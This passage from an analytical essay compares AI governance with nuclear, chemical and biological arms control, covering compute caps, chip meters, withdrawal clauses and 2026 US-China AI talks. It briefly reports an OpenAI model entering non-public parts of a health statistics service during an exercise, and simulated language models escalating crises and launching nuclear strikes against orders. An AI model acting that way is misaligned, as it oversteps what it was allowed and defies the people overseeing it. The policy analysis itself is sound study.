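| Stored model weights | Very low | High once anyone can download them | Almost nothing |
| Everyday use | Low | Very high | Mostly the effects |

A large training run resembles nuclear technology more than chemical or biological technology. Like enrichment plants, large runs are few, expensive and dependent on equipment from a small number of suppliers. The same run can produce a model that writes contracts and plans air strikes, just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. The comparison is weaker when the run shares a building with other work, such as handling email, because an enrichment plant has no unrelated uses.

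Stored weights are much more like bacteria. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief needs to copy it only once. Further copies cost almost nothing, and the owner still has the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. An inspector who found the file could not tell from it what its owner planned to do. There is no point in searching for copies of a published model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes that a developer cannot enforce any safeguard once people have downloaded the weights, and reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

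A user can turn a civilian model to a military purpose by typing a different instruction. A software company could use GLM-5.3's skill with security fixes to test its own browser, but the same conversation could also help an attacker. An inspector would therefore have to read the conversation and guess the user's intentions. Because people use the technology in nearly 150 countries, that would mean reading much of the world's business and private correspondence.

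### Vaynman and Volpe's verdict

Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look the same as civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose deep in the code, so an inspector would need to examine how a system works inside. But they also expect armed forces and companies to build AI into so many other things that a government would refuse such an inspection, for fear of exposing both its weapons and its industry. They think this problem will remain even when states better understand what AI can do.

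The verdict follows from their theory and is convincing for stored weights and everyday use. But their evidence for it is indirect, because they left supporting technologies out of their test, and AI is mostly a supporting technology. They were also thinking of controls on military applications, which an inspector would have to tell apart from civilian ones. A limit on building the most powerful models, whatever their purpose, is a different kind of control.

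Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states instead agree on how they may use AI, without restricting the technology itself. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and each would know if its own grid failed. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for an attack on a power grid, which engineers can repair, but much less so for a man-made epidemic. Such an agreement would also not address the fear that a powerful enough model could escape human control.

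### A cap that ignores purpose

If a treaty instead limited the computation anyone may use to train a model, an inspector would not have to tell military from civilian training, because both would count. The INF Treaty's ban likewise covered missiles with both nuclear and conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind a missile carried. Cheating would also be harder to explain away than it is with biological weapons, where a government can present a weapons laboratory as a vaccine plant. Saying that a model was for hospitals would not excuse training it with more computation than the treaty allowed.

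An AI cap would also restrict civilian research. Germany and Japan could give up nuclear weapons and keep their power stations, but a country under a cap would give up some medicine and science along with the weapons. The six leading companies would have more to lose than the chemical industry did in 1993, because the cap would apply to their main product.

A cap would still require an inspector to tell large training runs from other large computations, such as serving customers. That is easier than judging intentions, but a developer could divide a run between several sites or move work out of the final run. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, nine-tenths of the research computing happened outside the final runs, and a cap that counted only final runs might miss it. Finke also points out that a cap would not stop progress, because methods and training data would keep improving. If better methods each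 year tripled what a developer could achieve with the same computation, then after three years a developer could do under a fixed cap what would take 27 times as much computation today, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

Falling computing requirements would also make cheating harder to see. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rival states can probably observe frontier projects now because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. The 60,000 H100s in the smuggling example would draw about 94 megawatts at New Carlisle's rate of power use. If better methods cut the computation needed threefold a year, about 2,200 of them could train an equally capable model three years later. Those chips would draw 3.5 megawatts, and from the outside the site would look like any other commercial data centre.

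A more serious objection is that inspectors could see more than they need to check the cap. The chips that train a model one month may serve banks and government departments the next, so an inspector with free access could learn about a data centre's customers, the design of the next model and how much computing power the country could use in a war. The cap therefore leaves the problem of integration, even though it removes that of distinguishability. It would also have to cover military data centres, or governments would train their models there. Military sites are the hardest to open, as biological weapons inspectors found in Russia.

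This matters less if an inspector needs little information. To check a cap, the inspector needs to know how many chips worked together and for how long, but doesn't need to see the data or the code. Ansari describes a proposal for operators to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's work. The X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory provided similarly limited information. But the proposal relies on the operator's honesty, which is a poor basis for a treaty between rivals.

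A meter inside the chip would give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari thinks a treaty meter could be breakable as long as it showed signs of tampering, like an IAEA seal. No working prototype exists. By one estimate he cites, development would take between eighteen months and four years, and getting the new chips into wide enough use would take another four years.

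That makes five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, the world's stock of unmetered chips is growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes such controls possible, may not last much longer than the work would take.

Even a perfect meter would reveal a country's total computing power, which the country may want to keep secret. China has received only about a tenth of the computing power added since 2022, and it might object to a full count of its chips, much as Britain once objected to revealing how little it had.

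## Proposed AI agreements that follow each model

Researchers have proposed AI agreements based on the missile treaties, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few recommend copying the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors, although that is the easiest kind of agreement for governments to sign.

### A cap agreed between Washington and Beijing

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) made an early case for learning from the missile treaties. Baker studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that a treaty on AI development would not have to be harder to verify than those were, if governments prepared for it. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets. Baker also recommended setting up a partial inspection system early, so that governments could expand it quickly once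 they had the political will.

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as Grok 4 took. Each government declares its large data centres, operators record how many chips each job uses, and inspectors check the records. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds

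or about nine and a half months, so two visits a year could catch a run before it broke the cap. The New Carlisle site could reach the limit in 41 days and would need a visit every month. The IAEA times its inspections on the same principle. But a company that linked several sites for one run would reach the limit sooner, so inspectors would also have to check the connections between sites.

The missile treaties are a good precedent for the number of parties, since all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Finke assumes a slightly larger group, China and the NATO countries, and expects them to press others to join.

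They are a weaker precedent for equal limits. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much new computing power as China. If both countries had the same limit on the size of each training run, the United States could carry out roughly seven runs at that limit for every Chinese one. A cap on each country's total computing power would restrain the United States and leave China room to grow. In 1972 the Soviet lead in launchers offset an American lead in bombers and warheads, but China has no comparable lead in chips or models to bargain with.

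Governments have also not made the preparations Baker called for. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are the least developed of the 20 he assessed.

Some researchers want stronger enforcement than any missile treaty had. In one idea Finke describes, each country's AI chips would need digital keys from all the other parties, so any party could stop the chips by withholding its key. A government would be reluctant to give a rival that power over data centres that also serve its banks and hospitals. Finke therefore assumes that no such system exists and that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

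### Chip tracking and an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders called in May 2023 for an international agency like the IAEA to oversee the most powerful AI. Haydn Belfield has since proposed a fuller plan, which Ansari summarises. Each country would regulate its largest training runs, and an International AI Agency would certify the countries whose rules were good enough. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, only certified countries could import advanced chips. If Brazil wanted 20,000 of these chips, it would first have to pass a law on large training runs and satisfy the agency that it enforced the law.

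The plan needs the support of the few places that make advanced chips and the machines used to make them. Taiwan is the most important, and Beijing would object to its signing a treaty as a separate state. The nuclear regime has dealt with this problem. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States.

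A common objection to modeling AI agreements on nuclear ones is that chips give off no radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Inspectors used neutron detectors, for example, to tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous.

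The objection is weaker when inspectors only need to find the chips. A bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, but a large training run takes tens of thousands of chips. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, 60,000 H100s weigh nearly 1,000 tonnes. The time a chip takes to answer a message also limits how far away it can be. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a computer in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, which is some 2,500 kilometres away. The method needs chips that can identify themselves reliably, and it doesn't show what they are computing.

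Countries without frontier AI might also resent the bargain, as many resent the NPT. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, some of which warn that a club of advanced countries would deepen global inequality. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), one of the proposals reviewed, tries to avoid this by promising to share AI's benefits widely, much as the NPT promises help with civilian nuclear energy. But the NPT also gave its members some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb. An AI agreement could not do the same while anyone can download a model that is about three months behind the best public ones.

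Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Moscow rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Beijing would see a chip agreement designed by Washington alone in much the same way. For now, Chinese companies are giving their best models away, while the United States restricts the chips that China can buy.

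### One limit for every country

A treaty on the chemical model would avoid this division by setting the same limit for everyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a set amount of computation anywhere in the world. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Their plan includes a global register of chips and identity checks on large buyers. The chips would stop any training run that reached the limit, and auditors would review supply chains and computing logs. The paper cites both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as models.

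They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting limit. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on companies that train models above this level. A group of 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 29 days. The world's computing power is equivalent to about 44 million H100s, enough for 4,400 such groups. The real number of sites with that capacity is lower, because some are far larger, but even 4,400 would be fewer than the roughly 5,000 chemical plants on the OPCW's list.

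The limit would have to change much more often than the OPCW's lists, which are rarely amended, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model reaches a known level of ability with less computation. By signing, governments would accept future cuts whose size they could not predict.

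Declarations would be easier to introduce. In October 2023 the United States ordered companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, though the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is practical. But he finds that the United States, the European Union and Britain all lack an independent way to check the computing figures companies report.

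Challenge inspections would work better for data centres than for models. The chemical convention allows a government to keep inspectors out for 108 hours. In that time, a government could not easily remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment, but it could copy a model and its training records elsewhere and delete the originals.

Applying the same training limit to everyone would also favor the leading companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention made the United States and Russia destroy their stockpiles, but a limit on new training would let the leading companies keep the models they already have. Everyone else would have to stay below a level that those companies had already passed. To avoid the NPT's inequality, a treaty would have to make the leading companies delete or share their best models.

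### Red lines without inspectors

Under the biological model, governments would agree on what AI must never do and trust each other to comply. Scientists from China and Western countries drew up a list of such red lines in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted ways to test models and enforce the rules. Governments might adopt the list without the enforcement, much as American and Soviet diplomats removed the provisions for investigations from Britain's draft of the biological convention.

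Governments could agree on a bare list quickly, since no company would have to open a data centre to inspectors and no army would have to reveal its computing power. Britain's draft of July 1969 became a treaty open for signature in less than three years. A list would also give governments and company employees a standard to cite when they objected to a project.

But red lines on ability are hard to define. Finke gives examples such as an AI that can spread copies of itself or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Finke notes that nobody has found a way to define such levels that a determined developer could not evade. Governments would also disagree about which abilities were too valuable to ban. Some models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3, may already cross a strict line on hacking.

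Most parties to the biological convention gave up a weapon they didn't want. No major government has reached that view of frontier AI, so governments would be much more tempted to break a ban that relied on trust alone. A government that wanted to cheat could hide a banned ability inside a permitted model, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work in civilian institutes. Good intentions also wouldn't prevent an honest government from breaking the rules by accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

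### A draft with parts from several treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) combines several of these models. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at almost all mental work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The same limits would apply to every member, as in the chemical convention. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4.

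Members would track chips much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups of chips pose little risk. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Checking compliance with that ban would be much harder than tracking chips, because a researcher can develop a better training method with very few chips.

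Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how a treaty limiting AI should end. None of the eight earlier treaties and treaty systems it examines sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has succeeded. Their terms for ending mainly cover a single country's withdrawal. An AI treaty needs terms for both, since a permanent cap could deny people new medicines long after researchers had made AI safe.

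Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a consensus among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Finke doubts that governments would readily accept the experts' judgement, because one might worry most about unemployment and another about human extinction. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to measure, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. With a fixed end date, companies could also stockpile chips and prepare to start large runs the day after the treaty expired.

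A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The NPT and New START set the notice period at three months, and the ABM Treaty set it at six.

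Four months' notice offers less protection against a member that already has a large data centre. The United States could obey the treaty until the last day of that period, start a training run at New Carlisle the next morning and match Grok 4's training about three weeks later. Other members would have to prepare their response during the notice period. Finke cites the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. That would make the treaty more stable, but governments unsure how AI will develop would be less willing to sign a treaty they could not leave.

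### Doubts about the precedents

Some researchers doubt that any of these treaties is a good guide. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, RAND, 2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that no single precedent fits AI. The most useful precedent depends on how dangerous AI proves to be and on whether building it requires physical resources that governments can control. This warning is reasonable, since large training runs depend on such resources but downloaded models do not. Governments may therefore have to choose a precedent before they know which kind of danger matters most.

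According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy mainly object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. They also argue that AI changes so quickly that it may be a different technology by the time negotiators finish a treaty on it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can help governments avoid repeating a failed policy, give them terms for describing rivalry between great powers, or make an ambitious idea seem worth discussing.

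That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an IAEA for AI would work. The review is also likely to make the analogy look useful, because it includes only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history. It would mostly have left out researchers who decided the comparison had nothing to offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) would rather make society more resilient than try to keep AI from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already too widespread for non-proliferation to work. They also fear that limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They favour defences against the harm itself, such as protecting computer networks from attack whether or not the attacker uses AI.

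The spread of open-weight models supports the case for resilience, and governments need defences with or without a treaty. But defences take time to build. Users are slow to install software fixes, and a new vaccine takes longer still, because factories have to produce billions of doses. A treaty that delayed a dangerous ability by even a year could give defenders time to prepare, so the two approaches can work together. Resilience also does little to address the fear that a future AI might deliberately defeat human defences.

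The programmer Jeremy Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of how capable it is allowed to be. He argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that strict licensing would give governments and a few large companies too much power. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend rules on how states use AI. Such rules leave civilian research alone and don't become outdated when training gets cheaper, but governments can enforce them only after the harm is done.

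Military decisions are a good case for rules on conduct, because the danger comes from the task as well as from the model. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and a few of their decisions involved violence or even nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These results are a reason to keep a person in charge, although simulations do not show how armed forces would use such models.

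### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That could make Beijing reluctant to share information.

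The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

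The incident channel resembles the agreements the United States and the Soviet Union made before they first limited their missiles. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in September 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. These agreements limited no weapons, but they got both sides used to exchanging sensitive information. SALT I, which set the first missile limits, followed eight months after the 1971 agreement.

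AI incidents are harder to define. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that neither government had explained what it would have to report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cited Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Both governments planned to discuss such details in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the United States discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two sides agree on what makes a risk serious, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what to do about a government that stays silent. It also proposed giving more countries a say. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release,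 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Exchanging test methods would be a confidence-building measure, like the annual returns under the biological convention. It would help each side understand the other's work but would not let either inspect the other's models.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026; roughly, "What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated the summit as part of it. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or a shared method for testing models.

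At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as applying this both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". The second phrase covers less, because a drone attack on a single lorry is a military decision but hardly a major action. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

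The Shenzhen understanding is closest to the biological model, since it sets a rule on conduct and provides no inspectors. It is much weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a written text that binds its parties. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or simply approved it. But both armed forces have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so the rule may hold without inspections where it matters most.

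The United States is following part of the NPT model without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These rules resemble the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they give China nothing in return for restraint and no right to inspect American data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own chips.
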